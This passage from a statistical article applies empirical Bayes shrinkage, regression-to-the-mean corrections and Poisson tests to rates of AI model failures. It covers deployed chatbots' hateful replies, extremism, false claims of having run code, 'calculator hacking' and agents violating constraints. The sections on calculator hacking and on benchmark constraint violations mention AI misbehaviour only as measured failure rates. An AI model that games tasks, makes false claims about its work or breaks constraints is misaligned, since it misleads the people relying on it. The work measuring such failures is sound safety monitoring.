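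The table continues the example. The count of 43 is also invented, on the assumption that the next 90,000 replies contained hateful content at about the measured rate. The 273 comes from applying the measured rate to OpenAI's full sample of about 700,000 replies.

| Replies | μ | Weight on forecast | Cases | Count alone, per 100,000 | Combined, per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
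| 10,000 | 4.1 | 42% | 8 | 80 | 63 | 32 to 106 |
| 100,000 | 40.9 | 7% | 43 | 43 | 43 | 31 to 56 |
| 700,000 | 286 | 1% | 273 | 39 | 39 | 35 to 44 |

By 100,000 replies, the forecast hardly matters. For a failure this common, the method is useful only for the first few tens of thousands of replies, which a popular chatbot can send within minutes. It stays useful longer if people have to check each reply or if the failure is much rarer.

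The table assumes that expected failures rise in proportion to exposure. Twice as many replies to the same mix of users should contain twice as many failures, but if the extra replies go to a new group of customers, the developer needs a new forecast. In contrast, *Beyond Empirical Bayes* finds that road crashes rise with traffic raised to a power between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the type of road, so doubling the traffic increases crashes by only 40 to 62%.

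### Intervals, and the next count

The posterior is a distribution, so it also shows how uncertain the estimate is. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true rate with 95% probability, if the model is right. For the 8 cases in 10,000 replies, the posterior has shape 3 + 8 = 11 and rate parameter 3/4.1 + 1 = 1.73. Cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves 3.2 to 10.6 cases per 10,000 replies, or 32 to 106 per 100,000. A spreadsheet's inverse gamma function gives these limits, but in most spreadsheets it takes 1 divided by the rate parameter in place of the rate parameter itself.

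The combined interval is 74 per 100,000 wide. The forecast alone gives an interval of 8 to 99, which is 91 wide, and the usual interval for a count of 8 with no forecast is 35 to 158, which is 123 wide.

These intervals describe the long-run rate. The next count will vary more, because it adds Poisson luck to the uncertainty about the rate. It follows a negative binomial distribution with shape k + x. If M is the combined estimate, scaled to the new exposure, then:

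mean of next count = M

variance of next count = M + M²/(k + x)

For the developer with 12 false claims, M is 9.9 and k + x is 15.2, so the variance is 16.4 and the standard deviation is 4.0. Next month's count has a 96% chance of falling between 3 and 18. A Poisson distribution with mean 9.9 has a standard deviation of only 3.1, so a developer who used it would see counts outside the predicted range too often.

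### A forecast that was badly wrong

For calculator hacking, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2. Suppose graders had found 4 cases in the first 10,000 replies. This count is also hypothetical, but it is close to the 3.5 expected at the measured rate.

The corrected forecast is 2.8 per 100,000, so μ is 0.28 and w is 3/3.28, or 92%. The estimate is 0.59 cases, or 5.9 per 100,000, which is only a sixth of the true rate. The count alone would have given 40 per 100,000. The 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 11.0 per 100,000, too narrow to include the true rate.

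More data corrects this slowly. With 35 cases in 100,000 replies, the estimate would be 18 per 100,000, about half the true rate. Even with 246 cases in 700,000 replies, it would be 31 per 100,000.

The forecast distorts the estimate so much because its weight, w, depends on μ. The model assumes that errors are proportional to the forecast, so a very low forecast implies a small absolute error and gets a high weight. The corrected forecast got a weight of 92%, but it would have got only 46% if it had been accurate, at 35.2 per 100,000.

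### Checking for conflict before averaging

A developer can check for this problem before combining the prediction with the count. If the prior is right, the count has a negative binomial distribution with shape k and mean μ, so the developer can calculate how likely the observed count was.

For calculator hacking, that distribution gives a 77% chance of no cases in 10,000 replies, 19% of one, 3% of two and 0.5% of three. The chance of four or more is about one in 1,500. Uncertainty about k doesn't change the conclusion, since the chance is about one in 1,000 if k is 2 and one in 2,900 if k is 8.

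The other two examples pass easily. The chance of 8 or more cases of hateful content was 13%. For the developer who found 12 false claims, the chance of 12 or more was 10%, compared with one in 1,100 for a fixed average of 4. Correcting the forecast and allowing for the usual size of forecast errors therefore removes most of the apparent conflict.

A developer tracking 20 behaviours has to account for that number when setting the threshold. At 5%, it could expect up to one false alarm each time it checked all 20. At 0.1%, at most 2% of these rounds of checks would produce any false alarms.

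When a count fails the check, the developer should look for an explanation instead of averaging the count with the forecast. The grader may have started flagging harmless replies, for example, or there may be a cluster of related failures or a fault in the simulation. Until the developer finds an explanation, it should report the forecast and the count separately and grade more replies. In this case the count was nearly right.

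The check can also miss a bad forecast. At the true rate for calculator hacking, 10,000 replies have a 47% chance of containing four or more cases. With 20,000 replies, the count must reach six to have a probability below 0.1% under the forecast, and at the true rate it has a 70% chance of doing so.

### A prior with two parts

Drug-safety analysts face the same difficulty. Most pairs of a drug and a side effect are unrelated, but a few are strongly related, and a prior that describes only the unrelated pairs would pull the estimates for real side effects down towards 1. DuMouchel solved this in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* by using a prior made of two gamma distributions.

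Dame, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Ontology–Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions*, set out the calculation. Each gamma distribution has its own shape and rate parameter, and a fifth number, ω, is the prior probability that a case belongs to one of them rather than the other. A computer chooses the five numbers that make all the observed counts most probable. For each case, the analyst then updates both gamma distributions separately, using the formula above, and updates the probability of each according to how well it predicted the count. If A and B are the two parts and P_A(x) and P_B(x) are their negative binomial probabilities for the observed count, then:

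probability of A after the count = ω · P_A(x) / [ω · P_A(x) + (1 − ω) · P_B(x)]

The final estimate is the average of the two estimates, weighted by these new probabilities. Dame and colleagues convert it to a geometric mean, as drug-safety analysts usually do. The geometric mean is less affected by very high possible values, but a developer who wants to predict the number of failures needs the ordinary mean.

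*Empirical Bayes Metrics with openEBGM* (2023), the guide to a free software package, fits such a prior to 17,189 pairs of products and symptoms, many of them involving dietary supplements. About 6.5% of pairs belong to a group whose ratio of true to expected reports averages 8.1, and the rest belong to a group that averages 1.1. One pair had a single report where 0.004 were expected, a ratio of 258. The method reduces it to 2.6, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 15.8. Another product had 16 reports of weight gain where 0.4 were expected, and its ratio of 39 falls only to 23 because it is based on more reports.

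For AI forecasts, the two parts are the ordinary misses and the occasional breakdowns. The ordinary part keeps m = 1.63 and k = 3. The numbers for the breakdown part are invented, because none of the 18 earlier forecasts had broken down and the data can't determine them. The breakdown part has a prior probability of 3%, an average ratio of 10 and a shape of 1, which allows almost any ratio from 0.3 to 37. The 3% is close to the 2.6% that OpenAI's smoothing formula gives for no breakdowns in 18 forecasts.

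The table shows the results for calculator hacking with different possible counts in 10,000 replies. All the rates are per 100,000.

| Cases | Count alone | One-part prior | Probability of a breakdown | Two-part prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.4 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.2 | 12% | 6.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 5.1 | 38% | 13 |
| 4 | 40 | 5.9 | 75% | 25 |
| 5 | 50 | 6.8 | 94% | 36 |

With four cases, the estimate rises from 5.9 to 25, much closer to the true 35.2. The 95% interval is 3 to 62, which is wide because the developer still can't be sure that the forecast has failed. That width seems fair for only four cases. For hateful content, where the forecast was sound, the same prior changes the estimate only from 63 to 64.

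The drawback is that the estimate becomes very sensitive to one or two events. Going from two cases to four quadruples it, so a single grading mistake can change it a lot. The estimate is less sensitive to the invented 3% prior probability of a breakdown. For four cases, it would be 19 if that probability were 1% and 29 if it were 10%. Even a rough guess at the probability is much better than using the one-part prior.

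### When shrinkage makes an estimate worse

Pulling a count towards a forecast, which statisticians call shrinkage, reduces the scatter but adds a bias if the forecast is wrong. For a failure whose true expected count is λ, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

w²(μ − λ)² + (1 − w)²λ

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the remaining Poisson noise. The raw count has no bias and an expected squared error of λ. Comparing the two, and substituting k/(k + μ) for w, shows that shrinkage helps when

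(μ − λ)² < λ(1 + 2μ/k)

For hateful content in 10,000 replies, this holds for true counts between 1.6 and 10.3, or 0.4 to 2.5 times the corrected forecast. If the gamma prior is right, about 14% of failures with this forecast will have true counts outside that range. The raw count would be a better estimate for those failures, but the developer can't tell in advance which ones they are.

For calculator hacking, shrinkage improves the estimate only when the true count is at most 1.7, and it was 3.5. The combined estimate therefore has a typical error of 3.0 cases, compared with 1.9 for the raw count.

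Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018) tested this approach on equipment at American nuclear plants. In *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, they compared nine ways to estimate how often pumps, compressors, chillers and other components fail, including several empirical Bayes methods. They made the estimates from records for 1998 to 2000 and tested them against the failure rates for 2001 to 2015.

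Three methods had the smallest errors: an empirical Bayes method that doesn't assume any particular shape for the prior, the James-Stein estimator (an older shrinkage formula), and the industry average. Their errors were sometimes about half those from using each plant's own record. The industry average's accuracy surprised Gribok and colleagues, because a statistical test had firmly rejected the idea that all plants have the same failure rate. The result suggests that three years of rare failures contain so little information about a single plant that ignoring its record can be better than relying on it.

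The results are less encouraging for the method described here. The versions that fit a gamma prior, either by the method of moments or by maximum likelihood, were in a middle group along with the plants' own records. The study doesn't explain why. A single gamma distribution may have fitted these plants badly. The average error also depends heavily on the few plants with the highest failure rates, so it is a poor guide to how well a method works for a typical plant.

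For pumps, even the best empirical Bayes method was less accurate than the plant's own record at 33 of 99 plants. Across all five types of component, this happened in 75 of 218 cases, about a third. Gribok and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy can be severe for a plant with an unusually high failure rate. Not all of the 75 cases involved unusual plants. Sometimes a plant's early record happens to match its later rate, and then any shrinkage moves the estimate away from that rate.

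The method therefore suits a developer that wants its whole list of estimates to be as accurate as possible. Someone responsible for one dangerous failure may reasonably care more about not underestimating how often it occurs, and should look at the upper end of the interval and the raw count as well as the combined estimate.

### Uncertainty in m and k

All the intervals so far treat m and k as known, so they are somewhat too narrow. Lindley made the same criticism of empirical Bayes in general. Polson and colleagues add that the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of fitting method. In OpenAI's data, this choice makes a small difference. The method of moments gives a k of about 3 and an estimate of 63 per 100,000 for hateful content, while maximum likelihood gives a k of 3.9 and an estimate of 60.

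In a full Bayesian analysis, the analyst gives m and k their own prior distribution, an approach Polson and colleagues trace to a 1981 paper by Deely and Lindley. The analyst calculates the posterior for every plausible combination of m and k, then averages these posteriors, weighting each by the probability of its combination given the data. The resulting interval accounts for uncertainty about the prior. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked on these problems before Lindley, regarded empirical Bayes as an approximation to this calculation.

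In a rough calculation for hateful content, allowing for uncertainty in m and k hardly changes the interval. Suppose k is 2, 4 or 8 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, which roughly covers its 95% range, and m is uncertain by about 15%, the standard error of the average ratio. The standard deviation of the estimate then rises by 7%, from 1.75 cases with k fixed at 4 to 1.87. The effect is small because the observed count already has about half the weight and doesn't depend on m or k.

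For calculator hacking, uncertainty about k is a minor problem. The one-part prior gives an estimate of 7.3 per 100,000 if k is 2 and 4.0 if k is 8, so averaging over k would still leave the estimate far below 35.2. A full Bayesian analysis would help only if it included the possibility of a breakdown and treated the frequency of breakdowns as uncertain. Whether the prior uses one gamma distribution or two therefore matters much more here than whether the analysis is empirical or full Bayes.

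Road researchers disagree about how much work full Bayes takes in practice. Carriquiry and Pawlovich argue that it may take less work overall, because engineers no longer have to fit a separate prediction model first. It can also answer more questions. For example, in their simulation of 20 junctions, a junction with 10 crashes one year and 2 the next has a 9.5% chance of being the most dangerous of the ten without signals. But the analyst has to choose priors for the parameters and check that reasonable alternatives give similar answers.

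*Beyond Empirical Bayes* gives a stronger reason for analysing everything together. Ohio had measured traffic on only 31% of its 408,304 road segments. In a simulation with a similar share missing, filling in the missing traffic figures first and then fitting the crash model gave an exponent of 0.39 for the effect of traffic on crashes. The true value was 0.70, and the interval was too narrow to include it. Estimating traffic and crashes together gave 0.701. The same risk arises for outside researchers who have to guess how much people use an AI system. But the joint model was too slow to run on the whole road network, so the study used about 120,000 segments, and it still recommends empirical Bayes where that method's assumptions hold.

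A developer with a few dozen past forecasts and logs of its own traffic can run the full Bayesian version in ordinary statistical software, or keep the simple formula and correct its intervals by resampling. With 18 pairs of forecasts and observed counts, for example, it draws 18 pairs at random, allowing repeats, then re-estimates m and k and recalculates the posterior. It repeats this a thousand times and pools the results. Laird and Louis proposed such corrections in 1987, and Polson and colleagues regard them as an implicit admission that full Bayes was the right approach. Resampling is still less work for a developer that already has the formula in a spreadsheet.

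## Regression to the mean and judging whether a fix worked

Suppose the developer's engineers respond to the 12 false claims by rewriting the system prompt, and reviewers find 7 the next month. Part of this 42% fall would probably have happened without the new prompt, because the combined estimate for that month was already below 12 before the prompt changed.

### Why bad records improve by themselves

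Claims data from the car insurer's 9,461 customers show how large this effect can be. The table, from *Empirical Bayes*, compares how many claims Robbins' formula and the smoother gamma fit predict for the next year.

| Claims this year | Drivers | Expected next year, Robbins' formula | Expected next year, gamma fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
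| 3 | 42 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.43 | 1.10 |

A driver with four claims this year can expect about 1.1 next year, a fall of more than 70%, without driving any better. Such a driver is probably worse than average and was probably also unlucky. The bad driving will continue next year, but there is no reason to expect the same bad luck. Drivers with no claims were on average a little lucky, so their average will rise from zero to about 0.16 claims.

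The gamma fit, with a fitted k of about 0.7, moves every driver's estimate 77% of the way from their own count to the group average of 0.21. That percentage is the weight w in the update formula, so w also tells us how much regression to the mean to expect.

If the insurer sent the 304 drivers with two or more claims on a course that taught them nothing, the course would still appear to prevent two thirds of their claims. These drivers made 711 claims this year. Robbins' estimate for each driver with two claims is the number of claims made by drivers with three, divided by the number of drivers with two. The estimates for drivers with more claims follow the same pattern. Multiplying each estimate by its number of drivers and adding the results gives the group's expected total for next year, which equals the 233 claims made this year by drivers with three or more. The insurer's total would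 not change, because the drivers with no claims this year would make about 1,300 next year.

These are predictions from a single year of data, but road researchers have observed the same effect. Vogelesang quotes Hauer and Persaud's remark that praying for road sections with three or more accidents in a year might seem to reduce accidents by 55%. Drivers with at least one traffic violation in one period have 60 to 80% fewer violations in the next. Regression to the mean doesn't explain all of that drop, because a few of these drivers lose their licences or end up in hospital.

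### Patching whatever failed most last month

An AI team that always works on last month's most frequent failure selects for bad luck in the same way. Suppose a developer tracks 20 failures, each with a true rate of 4 a month. The highest of the 20 counts will average about 8, but the next month that failure will average 4. A team that patched the top failure every month would see its count halve, on average, even if none of the patches worked, and another failure would then top the list. In reality the true rates differ, so the top failure is usually worse than the others and its count falls by less, but some of the fall is still luck.

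Rerunning failed tasks raises the same problem. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes a system that automatically patches the prompts, tools and connecting code around an AI agent. After a patch, 57 to 59% of the previously failed tasks in the same batch passed. An agent whose behaviour varies from run to run would pass some of them on a second attempt without a patch.

The study also reports that 14 to 19% of the tasks that had passed now failed, so the fixes can be compared with the new failures. If a patch did nothing, and nobody chose the batch for its results, about as many tasks should switch from fail to pass as from pass to fail, so the patch's effect is the difference between the two numbers. Patches that changed only the agent's instructions fixed 58% of failures and broke 17% of passes. If 40 tasks in 100 had failed at first, these rates would mean 23 fixed and 10 broken. If only 20 had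 failed, they would mean 12 fixed and 14 broken, so the agent would be slightly worse. The break-even point is about 23 initial failures in 100. Patches that changed what the software could do fixed 55% of failures and broke only 8% of passes, so their break-even point is about 13 in 100.

### The before-and-after procedure

The Highway Safety Manual's *Safety Effectiveness Evaluation* (2009) advises against simply comparing the counts before and after a change, because this ignores regression to the mean and general trends. The usual alternative is to compare the later count with an estimate of what it would have been without the change. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the developer's forecast of 4 is already calibrated and k is 5, as in the road example from *Beyond Empirical Bayes*.

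1. **Estimate the expected count before the fix.** The forecast's weight is 5/(5 + 4), so the estimate is 5/9 × 4 + 4/9 × 12 = 7.56.
2. **Adjust for exposure.** Multiply by the predicted count for the later period, divided by the predicted count for the earlier one. If use hasn't changed, the ratio is 1 and the expected count stays at 7.56.
3. **Divide the later count by the expected count.** This gives 7/7.56 = 0.93, a fall of 7%.
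4. **Apply the small-sample correction.** Divide by 1 + v, where v is the variance of the expected count divided by its square. Here v is 1/17, so the corrected ratio is 0.875.
5. **Calculate the standard error.** It is 0.39.

Step 4 includes a correction because noise in the expected count raises the ratio on average, just as noise in past forecasts raises m. The correction appears in the Montana primer by Powers and Carson, who give the variance as (1 − w) times the expected count. Dividing that variance by the square of the expected count gives (1 − w)/7.56, or 1/17. The result always equals 1/(k + x).

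The standard error combines two sources of noise. The later count is Poisson, so its relative variance is 1/7. Adding the 1/17 gives 0.202, whose square root is 0.45. The standard error is therefore about 45% of the ratio of 0.875, or 0.39.

With this much uncertainty, the difference between 0.93 and 0.875 is unimportant. The data are about as consistent with a prompt that removed most of the failures as with one that made them somewhat more common. A more direct check is the probability that a month with no fix would have had 7 or fewer false claims. This probability is 53% under the negative binomial distribution for the next count, which has a mean of 7.56 and a shape of 17. The count would have had to be 2 or fewer for the probability to fall below 5%, and a fix that halved the failure rate would produce a count that low only 30% of the time.

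Changes in use can easily affect the number of failures more than the fix does. The table shows the same calculation for a later count of 7 with different amounts of use after the fix, assuming that failures rise in proportion to use.

| Use after the fix | Expected without the fix | Ratio | Corrected ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down 25% | 5.7 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 0.52 |
| Unchanged | 7.6 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
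| Up 25% | 9.4 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Doubled | 15.1 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar (2016), in *Reliability of Safety Management Methods*, also adjust for general trends. They recalculate the calibration factor every year from similar sites that had no treatment, so that the effect of a mild winter or a change in crash reporting isn't credited to the treatment. An AI developer could do the same with failures that the new prompt should not affect. If those fell by 10% in the same month, perhaps because the mix of users changed, the expected count would drop from 7.6 to 6.8, and the observed 7 would be slightly above it.

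### How well the procedure works

Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar tested the empirical Bayes method on ten years of simulated crashes at sites where nothing had changed, so the correct ratio was 1. The 50 sites with the most crashes in the first five years had 338 in that period and 237 in the next five. The simple comparison gave a ratio of 0.70, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.82, which an engineer would have reported as a clear success, but the empirical Bayes ratio was 0.99. For the 100 sites with the fewest crashes, the simple ratio was 1.29 and the empirical Bayes ratio was 0.95. Across the four groups tested, the empirical Bayes estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.06, and none differed from 1 by more than chance would explain.

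They also collected 31 results from real road improvements. In 23 of them, a comparison that adjusted only for traffic gave a larger estimated reduction in crashes than empirical Bayes did. For example, better signs and markings on curves appeared to cut injury crashes by 36% when adjusting only for traffic, but by 18% with empirical Bayes. The choice of method therefore matters in practice, but these results can't show which method is right because nobody knows the true effects. The evidence that empirical Bayes is more accurate comes from the simulation.

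Even a very long record after the fix would leave a lot of uncertainty in the developer's case. It would reduce the noise in the later count, but the 1/17 term from the earlier period would remain, so the standard error could never fall below 24% of the ratio.

Pooling several fixes helps with both kinds of noise. *Evaluation of Highway Safety Improvement Projects and Countermeasures*, a technical report on projects in Texas, pools 387 projects on road segments, with an overall ratio of 0.84, and separately pools 70 projects at intersections, with a ratio of 0.74. If a developer had ten independent fixes with the same numbers as the rewritten prompt, it would compare 70 later failures with 75.6 expected. The corrected ratio would be 0.92, with a standard error of 0.13. The developer could use this ratio to judge whether its fixes tend to work, but not to identify which ones did.

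### Ranking failures and models

A developer choosing what to fix first needs to know which failure has the highest true rate, but luck also affects how failures rank by observed count. Suppose two failures each had a forecast of 4, with k = 5, and reviewers found 12 cases of one and 8 of the other. The combined estimates are 7.6 and 5.8. The first failure has a 77% chance of being more common, so a developer that always chose the higher count in this situation would be wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

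For a longer list, the analyst draws one possible rate for each case from its posterior distribution, ranks the cases by those rates, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of a case's ranks is its rank interval. Kolomiiets did this for runway incursions at 565 American airports. At the median airport, the interval was 134 places wide, almost a quarter of the list, even though the data covered 17 years. Kolomiiets could place 199 airports above the national median and 209 below it, each with at least 90% probability, but couldn't place the other 157 on either side with that much certainty. Ranks were much more certain at the extremes. Joplin, which had the highest rate, had an interval of 562nd to 565th, where 565th is the worst.

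The Federal Aviation Administration's list of problem locations is based on raw counts and covers 77 airports. Nineteen of them have rank intervals that include the median, so they may be ordinary airports that were busy or had a bad year. The list also leaves out 140 of the 199 airports that Kolomiiets flagged.

Kolomiiets's own list is less solid than these figures suggest, because it depends on how exposure is measured. Leaving out local flights, many of them training circuits, moved 66 airports into or out of the flagged group. Incursions also rose less than proportionally with traffic at airports of every size, so a rate per movement makes busy airports look safer than quiet ones. The statistical method mattered much less. Of the 199 airports with the highest empirical Bayes rates, 190 were the same as in the full Bayesian analysis. An AI developer comparing models should therefore check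 whether the ranking by failures per reply stays the same per conversation or per tool call before worrying about the choice of prior.

How often an airport had incursions was also a poor guide to how severe they were (rank correlation −0.08). If AI failures behave similarly, a team that fixes the most frequent ones first could spend months on minor problems.

### When the correction fails

The result depends on the forecast, so a different reference group can change it. With the developer's record of ordinary misses as the reference group (m = 1.5, k = 3.2), the expected count is 9.9 instead of 7.6. A later count of 7 then gives a corrected ratio of 0.66, with a standard error of 0.30. The same two months of data now suggest a fall of about a third, although they are still consistent with no effect.

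A forecast that was badly wrong can make a good fix look harmful. For calculator hacking, four cases in 10,000 replies would have given a combined estimate of only 0.59, because the forecast was low. If a fix then halved the true rate and graders found two cases in the next 10,000 replies, the developer would compare 2 with 0.59 and conclude that the fix had roughly tripled the failure rate. The developer should check whether the forecast conflicts with the earlier count before using either to judge a fix.

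The forecast must also be made without data from the bad month. If the developer saw the 12 false claims, raised its forecast from 4 to 9 and then ran the procedure, the expected count would be 10.9, and the developer would again credit the fix with most of the drop caused by regression to the mean. The same happens if an analyst refits the prediction model with the bad month included. One site among hundreds hardly affects a road engineer's model, but one bad month could make up much of an AI developer's data on a rare failure.

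Finally, the method assumes that the true rate would have stayed the same without the fix. Suppose a prompt circulating among users raised the true rate to 12 for a month, after which interest faded and the rate returned to 4. The procedure predicts 7.6, so if a useless fix is followed by a count of 4, the corrected ratio is 0.50 and the fix appears to have halved the failures. If the higher rate would have lasted without a fix, the method underestimates the fix's effect. A fix that cut the rate from 12 to 7 reduced it by 42%, but the method estimates a reduction of 12%.

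A longer record from before the fix helps distinguish these situations. The Federal Highway Administration's *Regression to the Mean* recommends averaging three to five years of crash data. If conditions at a site have changed a lot, it suggests waiting for them to settle before judging the site. Suppose the developer had also counted 3, 5 and 4 false claims in the three months before the month with 12. The four-month total would be 24, against a forecast of 16. The expected count would then be 5.5 a month, so a later count of 7 would look like a small increase.

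Fixing one failure can also make others more common. Vogelesang notes that when engineers treat a dangerous spot, accidents often increase at neighbouring ones. Drivers may become less careful at the neighbouring spots, or those spots may have gone untreated because they happened to have few accidents, in which case their counts could be expected to rise anyway. Similarly, a prompt that stops a chatbot from claiming to have run code might lead it to claim that it "checked" the code instead. The developer should count such related failures too, and compare each count with the number expected without the fix rather than with last month's count.

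### Testing a fix with a randomised rollout

All of these problems come from having to guess what would have happened without the fix, which randomisation makes unnecessary. The developer gives the new prompt to a random half of its users and keeps the old one for the rest. Both halves come from the same bad month, so regression to the mean, passing trends and changes in the grader affect them alike. The ratio of the two failure rates then measures the effect of the prompt, without a forecast, a k or a reference group. The Highway Safety Manual describes the same design for roads but says that highway agencies are generally reluctant to choose sites at random. Randomising is far easier for a software company, which can change what each user gets without building anything.

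Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an ordinary comparison group corrects for trends but not for regression to the mean, because the treated sites had unusually bad records and the comparison sites usually didn't.

However, randomisation needs a lot of failures. If the two halves get equal use and the fix does nothing, each failure is equally likely to come from either half. If the fix halves the failure rate, on average a third of the failures will come from the half that has it. Detecting this difference with 80% probability, at a one-sided 5% threshold, takes about 55 failures in total. If a failure would occur 7.6 times a month without the fix, a developer would see about 5.7 a month during the test, which would therefore take nearly ten months. With ten times as much use, it would take about one month. Vogelesang similarly notes that tossing a coin to decide which of two similar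 road sites to treat is unlikely to give a significant result, because each site has so few accidents.

Leaving half of all users with a known dangerous failure for ten months is also hard to justify. A staggered rollout is a compromise in which the developer randomly divides its users into groups, gives the fix to one more group each week, and compares the groups that have it with those that don't in the same week. Everyone gets the fix within a couple of months, but the comparison is weaker than a long test with equal halves. The order has to be random, because if the developer starts with its own staff or its smallest customers, the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the fix. The developer should also assign whole accounts rather than single replies, since failures within an account are often related.

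For very rare failures, the developer can get more data by running the old and new versions on the same saved conversations or test scenarios. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) does this for nine pairs of older and newer models, using the same 40 scenarios. The rate of violations fell in five pairs and rose in four. The clearest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. Chance would not easily explain either increase, but they are the most extreme of nine results, so the true increases are probably somewhat smaller.

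The scenarios must not be the ones that led the team to the failure, or selection will bias the result again. *EvalRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing and repairing AI models, therefore judges each repair on paired results from held-out examples. This makes the comparison fair but leaves relatively few examples of each kind of failure, so even repairs that work are hard to confirm by the standard of evidence set in advance.

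## Telling a real change in risk from chance

Suppose the developer counts 4 false claims one month and 9 the next, without releasing a new model or a fix in between. More people may have used the chatbot, the grader may have caught more of the failures, or users may have brought more of the tasks on which the model tends to fail. The model may also have become more prone to the failure, or the increase may be due to chance.

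| What may have changed | How to check |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Divide each count by the number of replies or agent runs in its period |
| Detection or reporting | Run one version of the grader on samples from both periods, and have people check flags from both |
| Mix of uses | Work out a failure rate for each kind of use, then average the rates using the earlier period's mix |
| Underlying rate | Replay the same conversations through the model as it was in each period |
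| Chance | Test whether the two counts differ by more than luck would explain |

A change in what people use a model for can have a large effect on the overall failure rate and still be easy to miss. Suppose the failure occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies about code and 0.5 of every 100,000 other replies. If code grows from 20% to 40% of use, the overall rate rises from 1.4 to 2.3 per 100,000, an increase of 64%, even though the rate for each kind of reply is unchanged.

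Changes in detection have misled experienced analysts. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an American monitoring team that tested its methods on two kinds of whooping cough vaccine. The older kind seemed to carry a lower risk of seizures, although earlier studies had led the team to expect a higher one. The raw data showed strong trends in seizure rates over time, most likely because the clinics had become better at collecting data.

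### Testing two counts

Chance is the easiest of the five to test. If two periods with exposures e₁ and e₂ have the same failure rate, the probability that any given failure falls in the first period is that period's share of the total exposure, e₁/(e₁ + e₂). For a fixed total number of failures, the number in the first period therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The calculation doesn't depend on the unknown failure rate.

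Williams and colleagues sampled about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Extremism fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 replies, or from about four failures to two. If exposure was equal and the true rate did not change, each of the six failures was equally likely to come from either model. The chance that two or fewer would come from GPT-5.2 is then (1 + 6 + 15)/64, or 34%, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is 69%. Six failures are too few to show whether the rate changed or stayed the same, because they are compatible with anything from a 95% fall to a tripling.

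The failure rate in the hate category fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000, or from about 76 failures to 36. If the underlying rate had not changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 5,000 times, so Poisson variation does not explain the drop.

The same test works with unequal exposures. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* compares bowel obstructions in the first 7 days after a dose of vaccine with those in the first 42 days after a placebo. If the vaccine had no effect, the vaccinated group would be expected to have 17.1% of these cases. In OpenAI's data, the rate of extremism failures rose again with GPT-5.4, to about 32 in 700,000 conversations. GPT-5.2 had 22% of the two models' combined conversations but only 2 of their 34 failures, which gives a p-value of about 0.02.

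Statistical software can give different two-sided p-values for the same data when the exposures are unequal. In *exactci*, Fay (2026) compares 2 events in 17,877 units of exposure with 10 in 20,000. One standard definition of the p-value gives 0.042 and another gives 0.061, so the developer should choose a definition before looking at the counts. The definitions agree when the exposures are equal.

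The binomial test is also too cautious when counts are small. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) proposes estimating the common rate from both counts together, then adding up the probabilities of all pairs of counts that differ at least as much as the observed pair, relative to their standard error. In one of the paper's examples, a seller finds no weed seeds in a sample of clover seed and the buyer finds three. The p-value is 0.25 with the binomial test and 0.088 with the proposed test. For extremism, the proposed test lowers the p-value from 0.69 to 0.48, which doesn't change the conclusion.

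### Why the Poisson test is too confident

Both tests assume that the failure rate stays constant within each period, but Williams and colleagues found that it varies. They calculated weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out weeks with unusually small samples. The median variation was larger within one model's deployment than between successive models. For the behaviours that varied most, above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger. A modest difference between two releases is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary drift within a deployment, but a very large one is more likely to come from the new model.

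Some of the drift in this comparison may come from OpenAI's own changes, because it updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during these deployments. Weekly counts are also small. GPT-5.1's sample contains about 50,000 conversations a week, so a failure that occurs 5 times per 100,000 replies would appear two or three times a week on average. Counts of 1 in one week and 4 in another would look like a fourfold change even if the true rate had stayed the same.

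A developer can estimate the real drift in the failure rate by subtracting the Poisson variance, which equals the mean, from the variance of the observed counts, as Hauer did for rail crossings. Suppose eight weeks with equal use have 12, 7, 15, 22, 18, 9, 11 and 14 failures. The mean is 13.5 and the variance is 23.7, so the variance of the true weekly rates is about 10.2. Its square root is 3.2, which gives a relative drift, τ, of 24% of the mean. Eight weeks are too few to estimate τ well, since chance alone would produce at least this much variation about 9% of the time.

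The overdispersed test adds the drift to the Poisson noise. When exposures are equal, it uses

z = ln(x₁/x₂) / √(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + τ₁² + τ₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the counts and τ₁ and τ₂ are the relative drifts of the two periods' average rates. With unequal exposures, rates replace the counts inside the logarithm. A z beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The formula is an approximation that works poorly for counts below about 10.

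For hate, setting both τ's to zero gives a z of 3.7, in line with the binomial test. Allowing for a weekly drift of 24% weakens the evidence, and how much depends on how long each rise or fall lasts. If each week's movement is independent of the last, much of the drift averages out over GPT-5.1's four weeks and GPT-5.2's seven, and the p-value is 0.003. If the rate drifts so slowly that it stays high or low for a whole deployment, the drift doesn't average out, and the p-value is 0.06.

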